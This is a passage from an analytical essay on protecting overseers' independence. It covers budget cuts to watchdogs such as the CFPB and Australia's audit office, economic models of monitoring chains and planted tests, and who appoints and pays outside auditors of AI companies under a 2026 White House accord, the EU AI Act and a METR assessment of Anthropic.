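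Courts rejected this reading three times. In December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson called it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, as Fortune (2025) reports. In March 2026 a federal court in California held that the bureau's director has a duty to request funding and no authority to calculate another institution's earnings. It also noted that Congress usually writes "net earnings" when it means profits. A court in Oregon agreed in September and held that the new acting director, Mark Paoletta, must request the necessary money, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). By then the administration had suspended the policy, as Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* notes.

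On the other side, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that reading "earnings" as all revenue creates a serious problem under the constitutional rule that Congress must authorise spending. The California court's reading still seems more natural, since an agency that Congress meant to shield from yearly votes would otherwise lose its money whenever interest rates moved unfavourably.

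After these rulings, the director still decides how much is "reasonably necessary". A director who wants a weak bureau could request only the minimum needed to carry out the duties listed in the law. An automatic transfer, with a power to return what the bureau did not need, would have prevented this.

Congress can also change the amount directly. In July 2025 it cut the bureau's funding cap from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5 per cent. Berry (2026) reports in *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* that all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill to restore the funding and lock it in. House Republicans would instead have Congress vote on the bureau's funding each year, according to Heltman (2026) in *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*. Annual votes would make the bureau answer to elected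 politicians, which is a fair aim for a body that writes rules for the public, but they would also give lenders a yearly chance to lobby for a smaller bureau.

### Cuts after an unwelcome report

In January 2020 the Australian National Audit Office reported that a minister's office had steered sports grants towards electorates the government hoped to win or hold. The minister resigned within weeks. The audit office later said it would have to audit fewer agencies because its funding had fallen, and many people suspected the government was punishing it for the report.

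The evidence that the government cut the office's funding to punish it for the sports report is mixed. The Canberra Times puts the cuts at A$6.4 million since 2013-14, but that period starts more than six years before the report, and the total doesn't show how much was cut afterward. The government then gave the office more money in the May 2021 budget. This could mean that it had never intended a punishment, or that the criticism had become embarrassing.

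Geoffrey Watson, a director of the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian think tank, told the newspaper that such decisions were "absolutely at the whim of the government of the day". The centre proposed that an independent tribunal, with members chosen by an all-party committee, set the budgets of watchdogs, as one already does for the pay of judges and politicians. Australia still relies on a weaker safeguard. A parliamentary committee must review the audit office's draft budget and make recommendations to both houses, but the government doesn't have to follow them. Burns (2026), in *Public Accounts and Audit Joint Committee*, presented the committee's statement for 2026-27 just before the May budget.

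The American case is much clearer. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains federal inspectors general, investigates complaints against them and runs a website that publishes their reports. It depends largely on contributions from the inspectors' own offices, but the White House budget office has to release the money before the council can spend it. The budget office refused to do so for the year that began on 1 October 2025, and the website went offline.

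The federal government shut down the same day for lack of a budget, but the council's problem was separate. A spokesman for the budget office justified the refusal by calling inspectors general corrupt and partisan. Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, objected, and the budget office released part of the money in November.

### Telling retaliation from saving

Governments need to save money, and an overseer can be wasteful. A budget cut that follows a critical report is by itself weak evidence of retaliation, because a busy auditor publishes critical reports every year and any cut will follow one.

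It helps to compare the overseer with similar bodies, before and after the report:

(overseer's cut − average cut elsewhere, after) − (overseer's cut − average cut elsewhere, before)

Suppose an audit office loses 12 per cent of its budget after a damaging report, while comparable agencies lose 4 per cent. In earlier years, the office lost 3 per cent and the other agencies lost 2 per cent. The gap has grown from 1 point to 8, so 7 points need another explanation. The explanation could be innocent, such as the end of a big computer project, but the government should be able to give it.

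The fall in the NAO's budget looks like ordinary saving on this test. The budget shrank by 1.5 per cent in real terms while the government was telling every department to find savings of at least 5 per cent by 2028-29. The NAO also proposed the figure itself, but this offers limited reassurance, because an overseer who expects a refusal may ask for less, and nobody would then record a cut.

The stated reason for a cut is often better evidence of motive than the size of the cut. An official who wants to save money will normally say what the overseer can do without and reduce its duties to match. In the case of the inspectors' council, the budget office instead attacked the inspectors' character. The cut also saved very little, because much of the money was already in the inspectors' budgets. The office could have looked for savings in far larger sums.

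It also matters who makes the cut. The White House budget office belongs to the administration that the inspectors examine, so it had a motive to punish them. The SEC had no such motive for cutting the PCAOB's budget, since the PCAOB inspects audit firms and not the SEC. A better explanation is that the SEC's chair wants cheaper and lighter regulation, whether or not that is good policy. The CFPB's case falls between these two. No single report seems to have provoked the attempt to cut off its money, but leaving an agency unable to do what the law requires goes beyond ordinary saving.

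An overseer who fears for next year's budget will react to a cut whatever its motive, so it is worth making punitive cuts difficult in advance. One way is to tie the budget to the spending under review. If an audit office received 0.02 per cent of everything the government spent, ministers could shrink it only by shrinking their own budgets or by openly changing the rule. But an auditor's workload doesn't closely follow spending, and a small department in chaos can take more work than a large one in good order. A simpler rule would make the government publish the overseer's own request next to the amount it proposes and explain any difference. Parliament and the press could then see a cut before it took effect.

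## Who holds overseers and appointing bodies to account

An overseer with a secure term and a protected budget can still be lazy, biased or corrupt, so somebody has to check it. But that checker could have the same faults and need a checker too, seemingly without end. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives.

### Why a longer chain may not help

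The natural response, adding another overseer at the top, can go very badly if neighbours in the chain can bribe each other, as Strulovici (2021) shows in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*. In the model, one monitor looks for a crime, the next checks whether the first made a false accusation, the next checks that check, and so on. The monitors care only about money.

Say the fine for the original crime is 100. The criminal would pay up to 100 for silence, so the monitor's reward for exposing the crime must be at least 100. But that reward tempts the monitor to accuse people without looking. If a false accusation leads to a fine 80 per cent of the time, the fine must be at least 100 / 0.8 = 125 to remove the temptation. A monitor who has made a false accusation would then pay up to 125 for silence, so the next monitor's reward must be at least 125, and the next fine about 156.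 Rewards grow by a quarter at every link:

reward at link n = 100 × 1.25ⁿ⁻¹

The reward reaches 931 at the eleventh link and 8,674 at the twenty-first. Eventually the money runs out, and nobody can trust the monitor at that link. The monitor below can then cheat without fear, as can the one below that, and so on back to the start of the chain. Strulovici concludes that truthful monitoring is impossible under these conditions unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit.

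The result holds only if every pair of neighbours in the chain can strike a corrupt bargain and nobody is honest for its own sake. One monitor whom everybody knows to be honest would end the chain of corrupt bargains, because the monitors below would have something to fear. This is a good reason to fill the top posts with people who have a long record of integrity and want no further job.

### Guardians in a circle

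In his 2007 Nobel lecture, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a way to avoid having a top overseer whom no one checks. As Strulovici describes it, B watches A, C checks B's oversight of A, and A checks C's oversight of B. Each has a reason to be honest because one of the others could report them.

The three could also agree to leave one another alone. If B catches A taking a bribe, A can threaten to report C, and C can press B to drop the matter. Each guardian therefore has some indirect control over the one who watches them. The circle works only if such deals are difficult to make or if the guardians gain from exposing one another.

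Under a similar arrangement, big American accounting firms reviewed one another's work until 2002, and each firm chose its own reviewer. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review weeks after Enron went bankrupt. The arrangement gave investors little warning, though the clean review doesn't prove collusion, since reviews dealt largely with a firm's procedures. The PCAOB's inspections replaced these reviews for auditors of listed companies.

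Mutual review is safer between bodies that have little to offer each other. For example, teams from other countries' audit offices have reviewed GAO several times, and a foreign auditor gains little by flattering it. But the office under review usually invites the reviewers, so it can still pick lenient ones.

Accountability in a democracy is circular. Voters elect a parliament, parliament appoints an auditor, and the auditor's reports help voters judge the government. Voters are too numerous to bribe individually, but few of them will read an audit report.

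### Testing the monitor with planted cases

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; final version 2012) starts with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner, and Bob, who counts the till every night and tells her whether the money matches the bills. If Ann pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting, and if she pays a bonus for reporting a match, he can do the same.

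In Rahman's solution, Ann takes money from the till now and then without telling Bob. If she took some, she pays him only if he reports a mismatch. If she took none, she pays him only if he reports that all is well.

The amounts can make guessing pointless. Say Ann takes money one night in ten, and pays 100 for a correct report on those nights and 11.11 on the others. Bob's average pay per night is then

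- always reporting a mismatch: 0.1 × 100 = 10
- always reporting that all is well: 0.9 × 11.11 = 10
- counting the till: 10 + 10 = 20

Counting earns him an extra 10, so he will do it if avoiding the effort is worth less than that to him. Ann never has to count the till herself.

Many organisations run tests like this. Rahman describes how the US Transportation Security Administration puts images of bombs on airport screeners' monitors, and how GAO investigators smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the patrols. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. The rechecks in Gujarat were similar, but they measured existing pollution instead of using a planted test case.

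The scheme assumes that Bob can't tell a planted mismatch from a real theft. If a waiter steals on one night in ten, Bob should still report every mismatch he finds, because the chance that Ann took the money is worth much more to him than the chance that she didn't. But if the waiter admits the theft to Bob and offers him a share, Bob knows that Ann didn't take the money, so he expects her to pay him for saying that all is well, and he also gets the bribe. Rahman concedes that the scheme is vulnerable if the worker being watched shares information with the monitor.

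Ann must also keep her word, because if only she knows what she took, she can lie about it to avoid paying Bob. She could prevent this suspicion by leaving a sealed note of what she took with a neighbour each evening. Someone then has to trust the neighbour, but comparing a note with a report is much easier than counting a till. Planted cases still require a last honest person, but they can make that person's job very small.

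Tests that use planted faults work best when the tester can make a convincing fake, as with missing cash or a weapon in a suitcase. A minister's secret favour to a friend is much harder to fake. An auditor can also learn to spot the faults that testers tend to plant and still miss others.

### Judging the last overseer by results

Voters usually can't set tests for the officials who oversee an agency, but they can see whether its projects succeed. Landa and Le Bihan (2015) ask in *Oversight and Hierarchies* whether this information is enough to keep a chain of overseers honest. In their model, an agency can work hard or not, and conditions can be good or bad. An overseer can spend resources to investigate both before deciding whether to keep the agency's head. Voters see only who kept or dismissed whom, and whether the project succeeded.

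Suppose an agency's hard work succeeds 80 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in bad ones, and conditions are good 30 per cent of the time. With one overseer, voters can encourage investigation only by rewarding the overseer for keeping the agency's head before a success or dismissing the head before a failure. But in bad conditions, failure is likely even after hard work, so the overseer dismisses even a hard-working head. The head then has no reason to work hard in those conditions.

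A second, senior overseer can solve this problem, in these steps:

1. Voters keep the senior overseer if that overseer kept the junior one before a success or dismissed the junior one before a failure.
2. If the agency works hard, a senior overseer who always dismisses the junior one is right 55 per cent of the time. One who learns the conditions, keeps the junior overseer in good ones and dismisses them in bad ones is right 73 per cent of the time. This gives the senior overseer a reason to investigate.
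3. The senior overseer is more likely to learn the truth if the junior one has already investigated, and keeps the junior one only after finding hard work in good conditions. The junior overseer therefore has a reason to investigate too.
4. The senior overseer ignores whether the junior one kept the agency's head. The junior overseer is therefore free to reward hard work in bad conditions as well as good ones, and the agency has a reason to work hard in both.

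The chain can end here because the voters don't need to understand the agency's work. They only need to see the result.

In the example, though, the junior overseer loses the job whenever conditions are bad, however good the investigation was. The junior overseer also gains nothing from treating the agency's head fairly, so a small bribe would change the decision. Landa and Le Bihan leave collusion out of the model, and their draft paper still lacks some proofs.

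The model also works only if results are hard to predict. A nuclear plant will almost certainly get through the year without a serious accident, even if its inspectors do no work. The senior overseer can bet on a safe year without reading anything, so no one in the chain has a reason to investigate. Judging overseers by results is therefore weakest for rare disasters, where careful oversight may matter most. The overseers must also decide before the result is known, because otherwise they can copy it.

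Landa and Le Bihan find that enabling the senior overseer to find the truth without the junior one's work can backfire, because the junior overseer then has less to gain by investigating.

### When each leaves it to the others

An appointing body can fail even if it is honest and wants good oversight. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two legislative committees that both want an agency to keep its costs down. Either can pay for an audit, and both learn what it finds.

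Say an audit is certain to find the truth, which is worth 6 to each committee. If the audit costs 5, one committee will buy it. If it costs 8, neither will, although the two together would gain 12. Oversight fails whenever

value to one committee < cost of the audit < value to both together

A committee will pay more if it gets something for itself, such as headlines about its fight against waste.

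Better audits can lower the chance of finding the truth. Suppose the truth is worth 10 to each of two committees, an audit costs 2.3, and each audit has a 60 per cent chance of finding the truth. A second audit raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 60 to 84 per cent. This is worth 2.4 to the committee that pays for it, so both committees buy audits. If audits improve and succeed 70 per cent of the time, a second one raises the chance from 70 to 91 per cent. This is worth only 2.1, less than an audit costs, so one committee stops paying and the chance of finding the truth falls from 84 to 70 per cent.

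Gailmard suggests that a party leader could enforce a division of the work, or that the legislature could make oversight less work for committees, as Congress did when it greatly expanded their staff in 1946. A simpler remedy is to make one committee responsible and publish what it does. But a single committee is easier for the agency to win over, so the others should keep the power to order their own audits.

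The model shows only that neglect is possible. In *Predicting Public Sector Accountability*, Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc (2015) compared the usual theory with research on public agencies. The theory predicts that agencies will try to avoid scrutiny and that their principals will pursue them. But researchers had often found that ministries, boards and parliamentary committees took little interest, while agencies volunteered information. Schillemans and Busuioc call this "forum drift", where a forum is any body an agency must answer to.

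Some of this neglect may be sensible. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators do better to wait for "fire alarms", complaints from people an agency has harmed, than to patrol every agency themselves. This works when the people harmed can see what went wrong. Gailmard points out that interest groups may not know how much of a project's cost the agency could have avoided, in which case they can't complain about it.

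Appointing bodies can also neglect appointments, as happened with the vacancy at GAO and one of the seats on Anthropic's board. A deadline like Missouri's, which passes the choice to someone else if it is missed, works without anyone having to watch the appointing body.

### Accountability without orders

An appointing body that takes its job seriously may go too far and tell the overseer what to conclude. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice considered German authorities that checked how private organisations handled personal data. State governments supervised these authorities and could overturn their decisions, but said they only made sure that the authorities obeyed the law. The Court ruled against the arrangement, partly because a government could have its own interest in a case and an authority might shape its decisions in advance to suit the government.

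The Court thought the authorities should still be accountable. It accepted that a parliament or government could appoint their heads, that parliament could require reports from them, and that courts could review their decisions. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), however, it objected to the chancellor's right to demand information about any part of a similar authority's work at any time. A minister who keeps asking about an unfinished investigation may influence it without giving an order.

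Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission answers to a parliamentary committee and an Inspector. *Beyond Labels* (Appleby and Partlett, 2026) explains that the committee reviews the commission's general performance and funding, but the law bars it from reviewing operations. The Inspector deals with complaints about particular cases. The Attorney-General proposes the Inspector, the committee must approve the choice, and the Inspector can't serve a second term.

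The Robodebt case tested this arrangement. Robodebt was an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from people on welfare. A public inquiry referred officials to the commission, which decided not to investigate. The commissioner, Paul Brereton, had declared a conflict of interest but had not fully withdrawn from the decision. In 2024 the Inspector found that his continued involvement was "officer misconduct". A former High Court judge then reconsidered the referrals and decided that an investigation was justified.

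This seems a good model for an appeal. The Inspector didn't tell the commission whom to find corrupt, and a person with no stake in the case made the new decision. If a minister had ordered the investigation, the result might have been the same, but the commission would have had reason to fear further orders.

In Victoria, the government held a majority on the parliamentary committee that oversaw the state's anti-corruption commission. The outgoing commissioner accused the government of using the committee to undermine the commission's work. A 2024 law limits the governing party to half of the committee's seats and bars its members from chairing it. Appleby and Partlett report that the committee has since held a serious inquiry into the law that governs the commission.

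In the Northern Territory, an Inspector can investigate complaints about the integrity commissioner and the auditor-general. But the government alone appoints the Inspector and sets the terms of employment, and the Inspector's staff come from government agencies that the commissioner may need to investigate. The government could therefore use the Inspector to put pressure on its overseers.

Some duties carry much less risk. An overseer that must publish its reasons can still reach any conclusion it can defend, and critics can challenge a bad argument. If it publishes its methods, others can repeat its work, although it should keep the dates of surprise visits secret. If it publishes its accounts, others can see whether it wastes money. In the UK, the Public Accounts Commission appoints an outside firm to audit the National Audit Office. That firm can criticise the office's spending but can't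 tell it which departments to treat leniently.

Publishing too early can still do harm, for example by naming a suspect before an investigation has found anything. Publication also takes staff time, which a hostile legislature could waste by demanding a new report every week. A fixed yearly report and a complaints procedure that can reject trivial cases would limit the time lost.

The people who choose and fund overseers should also have to give reasons for their decisions. In the Australian Capital Territory, the Speaker of the Assembly recommends a budget for each integrity agency after consulting it. If the Treasurer proposes less, the Treasurer must explain why to the Assembly. Appleby and Partlett want similar rules across Australia, with an independent panel to recommend the amounts.

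### How far the law predicts conduct

Appleby and Partlett argue from a set of Australian cases that calling an agency independent in law achieves little if the government still controls its money, its appointments and the people who oversee it. The statistical evidence on European regulators is mixed. Gilardi and Maggetti found only a weak link between formal and actual independence, which may not be real, while Hanretty and Koop found a clear link in a larger sample.

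Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined more than 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 Western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job where the regulator had more formal independence. The reason may be that ministers who can't give a regulator orders care more about who runs it. This result is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's finding, because a new government may find it hard to remove a regulator whom the old one chose for party reasons. Laws that protect an overseer's term and budget but let ministers make the appointment may therefore make the appointment more political.

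The link between law and practice also seems to vary between countries. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), found that greater legal independence tended to go with lower inflation in industrial countries, but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation tended to be higher where the central bank's governor changed more often. This does not prove that turnover caused inflation, since high inflation can also lead to a governor's removal, but it suggests that the legal term of office was a poor guide to how long governors actually served. In Argentina, the legal term was four years, but by custom governors resigned whenever the government changed, and sometimes when only the finance minister did.

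## Outside auditors of AI companies

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised the US government that they would hire outsiders to check their AI safety controls. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made the promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Later announcements list SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

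*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

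The Accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

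Oddly, these deadlines let a company choose its auditor a month before it must have the standard that the auditor will measure it against. Even a strict auditor can do little if that standard is weak. The auditor could help write a better one, but would then be checking its own work.

### Who controls the auditor

Under the Accord, each company chooses and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor sees, and can hire a different firm the next year. Italian mayors had less power over their auditors, even before the 2011 reform.

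Having the board committee hire the auditor could improve matters. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors has had to appoint, pay and oversee the financial auditor of any company listed in the United States. The Accord's committee has the weaker role of receiving the auditor's reports. Extending its powers would place little burden on the companies and would make the auditor somewhat more independent of the managers whose work it checks. But directors answer to shareholders, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who own no shares.

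The pact names no auditors and has no legal force, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Mascellino, the text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. A report that only a board committee has to receive will do little to build that confidence.

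Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, an evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work.

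In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Duggan's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), published by EY, one of the largest accounting firms, advises boards on more active oversight.

All of these firms sell audits or similar services, so they gain if companies have to buy more. Accreditation rules could also favour established firms over small research groups that know more about AI. The firms' complaint about the Accord is still correct, because a careful audit costs more than a careless one, and a company that only wants a certificate will buy the cheaper one.

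### Managing conflicts of interest

The most detailed plan for these audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), appeared eight months before the Accord. It proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of the leading AI companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they too have an interest in this market.

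They want a fee that does not depend on the result but think this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They call for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Under the Accord's timetable, six companies will have hired auditors under the existing payment arrangements by then.

Their other safeguards come mostly from financial auditing.

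- Income: an audit firm should not depend heavily on one client. Other professions often treat 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees as the danger point.
- Shares: a lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold.
- Other work: the firm should keep audits strictly separate from consulting.
- Cooling-off periods: people should wait before they move from an AI company to its auditor, or in the other direction.
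- Contracts: standard terms should make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor.

The income limit is hard to apply in such a small industry. An auditor that worked only for the Accord's six signatories, for equal fees, would get about 17 per cent of its income from each. To bring each share down to 10 per cent, it would have to earn 40 per cent of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may need to be higher for AI.

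The rules on shares and cooling-off face a similar problem, because many of the people who understand these models used to work for the companies and still own shares in them, which employees of private companies often can't sell at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They admit that the lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They suggest requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

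Under the proposal, the board, senior executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to leave out, an arbitrator would decide.

This handles disclosure much better than the Accord does, but it does not settle who should appoint and pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues discuss insurers, regulators, customers and levies as possible payers but recommend none, because there is so little evidence. That caution is reasonable for AI specifically, but auditors in Gujarat who were chosen by lot and paid from a central pool filed far fewer false reports, which is some reason to try a similar arrangement without waiting for more research.

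### Choosing an assessor in Europe

The European Union's AI Act lets the makers of most "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, check their own compliance. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need an outside assessor, called a notified body, which a national authority has approved. The maker may choose any notified body and pays for the assessment. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

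The Act makes opinion shopping harder. A company has to declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses an approval has to tell the others. So a company can't quietly sound out five assessors at once, as in the earlier example, but it can still pick the one with the most relaxed reputation. Companies have no choice of assessor for certain sensitive biometric systems, including those for the police and immigration authorities, because a public authority does the assessment.

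Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply with the Act, and companies that sign it agree to independent external evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that this commitment applies only as far as a company can find qualified assessors. A company could therefore avoid an external evaluation by not looking very hard for assessors. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company has no say in the choice of experts.

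The EU has more experience with audits of online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, companies whose platforms or search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They choose the auditor, but it may not sell them other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it. A firm may audit the same company for at most ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

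Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), while the Act was still a draft, that the platforms could capture their auditors. With only a few very large platforms to audit and few firms able to do it, the auditors would depend on a handful of rich clients. A ten-year limit does little to reduce this dependence, since a firm that loses one platform will want to work for another.

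The first audit reports came out in late 2024, with large accounting firms doing much of the work. Several gave the platform a negative overall opinion, though under the Commission's rules one unmet duty is enough for that. Some auditors reached no conclusion about duties that the Commission was already investigating, where an outside view would have been especially useful.

Annual audits have continued since then, but we still can't tell how many faults the auditors miss or leave out. No public programme rechecks a random sample of the auditors' work the way the researchers in Gujarat did. A negative opinion shows that an auditor was willing to report something, but not that it reported the worst thing it found. These reports are therefore only weak evidence against the warning from Laux and colleagues.

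### American state and city laws

American states have mostly asked AI companies for information instead of audits. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits starting in 2030.

Illinois has passed an AI safety law that requires an audit. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The complaint has some merit, but the profession might never develop if nobody had to buy its services. A long delay between passing such a law and enforcing it would give firms time to train auditors.

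Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to screen job candidates to get a yearly audit for bias and publish a summary. The employer can choose and pay the auditor, who must not have helped to build or use the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports on only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, and the city lets employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so the researchers could not tell which employers were breaking it. An employer that expects a bad result can therefore avoid publishing it without finding a lenient auditor.

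### What METR could not publish

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

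Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, because if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, a detailed account of how one company accelerated it could make the problem worse. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and a reader of the redacted report can't tell which motive was behind the redactions.

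Fees explain little of the pressure on evaluators such as METR. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. But it can't study a company's internal data without the company's consent, so the prospect of future access can influence a non-profit evaluator much as the prospect of future fees influences an accounting firm. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure in general and point out that companies take part voluntarily and largely set the terms.

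A company that controls what an evaluator publishes can mislead readers even if the evaluator is honest. If the evaluator has five worrying pieces of evidence and three reassuring ones, a company that may remove any four can leave readers with one worrying piece and three reassuring ones. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. METR was able to publish its estimate, and it said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers who trust METR have therefore learnt a good deal, but they can't check its reasoning.

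Five days after the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, or Anthropic may have been planning it anyway.

An evaluator that sees a company's unredacted documents can tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable. Brundage and colleagues mention that METR once did this after reading the full version of a company's safety document. Every contract should give evaluators this right. However, the company must still agree to the contract, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may judge the redactions generously.

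A legal duty to show a regulator the full report would be a stronger safeguard. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove confidential parts of an audit report before publishing it, but must send regulators the complete version and explain what it removed. If a similar rule had applied to Anthropic, a regulator could have judged whether the company had redacted the report honestly, and competitors would have learnt nothing more.

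### Five proposals

| Proposal | Who appoints the overseer | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verification bodies | The company, from bodies that the government has licensed | The company | Companies may flock to the most lenient body |
| Assignment from a pool | A public body, by lot or by skill | The company at a fixed price, or a central fund | The pool may be very small |
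| Industry levy | Someone other than the payer, if the rules are good | All the companies, by formula | A few large payers can lobby to shrink it |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | Politicians can influence the tests or hide the results |
| Dario Amodei's proposal | Congress would have to settle this | Congress would have to settle this | Evaluators inside a company may grow close to it |

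In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The government would set the results these regulators must achieve and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could take away the licence of any that did badly.

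Competition among regulators could well produce better tests, since governments are slow to develop them. But companies choose their regulator, so regulators would also compete to be lenient. The threat of revoking a bad regulator's licence works only if the government can tell that the regulator is bad. The government could learn this from results fairly soon for common harms such as fraud, but not for rare disasters. For those, it would have to recheck a sample of the regulators' work, which requires its own experts.

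Some versions of the idea would also protect certified companies against lawsuits. This would encourage companies to take part, but it would give them even more reason to seek a lenient certifier.

A public body could instead assign each company an auditor from an accredited pool, perhaps for three years at a time. The company could still pay the auditor, as plants in Gujarat do, provided someone else set the fee.

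A levy determines only who pays, so it also needs a good rule for appointments. With such a rule, even a small levy would pay for a lot of oversight. A charge of 0.1 per cent on annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. That is somewhat more than the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which Brundage and colleagues put at £66 million. The levy could be based on revenue or spending on computing power, and its formula should be set in a law that the few large payers can't easily get changed.

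Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful about insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk and so want accurate audits. This makes sense for the losses an insurer covers. But an insurer can't lose more than the policy limit or its own capital, so it has much less reason to care about a disaster that would bankrupt it. Insurers may also exclude the risks they find hardest to price.

### Evaluators who work for the government

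Government evaluators don't depend on fees from AI companies, and some can see classified information about threats such as cyberattacks. The UK's institute has published more about its methods and findings than most, according to Brundage and colleagues. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, as summarised in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

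The White House then refused to publish the framework it uses for these evaluations, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A group of AI policy advocates wrote to Trump on 9 September to ask for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Besides the companies' influence, another worry is that voters can't tell whether the government applies the same tests to a company it likes and one it dislikes.

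Some secrecy about test questions is necessary, because a company could train its models to pass a test it had seen in advance, and some questions about biological weapons are dangerous in themselves. But these reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret. A government could publish which risks it tests for, who decides whether a model has passed, and how a company can appeal, without revealing the questions.

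### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went well beyond the Accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

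These powers would fix two defects of the Accord. A company could no longer end the arrangement when it became inconvenient, and a bad finding could have consequences. Consequences matter because, as Gujarat's experience suggests, honest reports may change little unless a regulator acts on them. The waiting period would also give evaluators time to finish their work before the company proceeded.

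The evaluators' independence would depend on details that the legislation would have to settle. If each company picked and paid its own evaluators, the law would make the Accord's arrangement mandatory without making the evaluators any more independent. If a public body picked them and they could report to it directly, the company would have much less control over what they saw and published.

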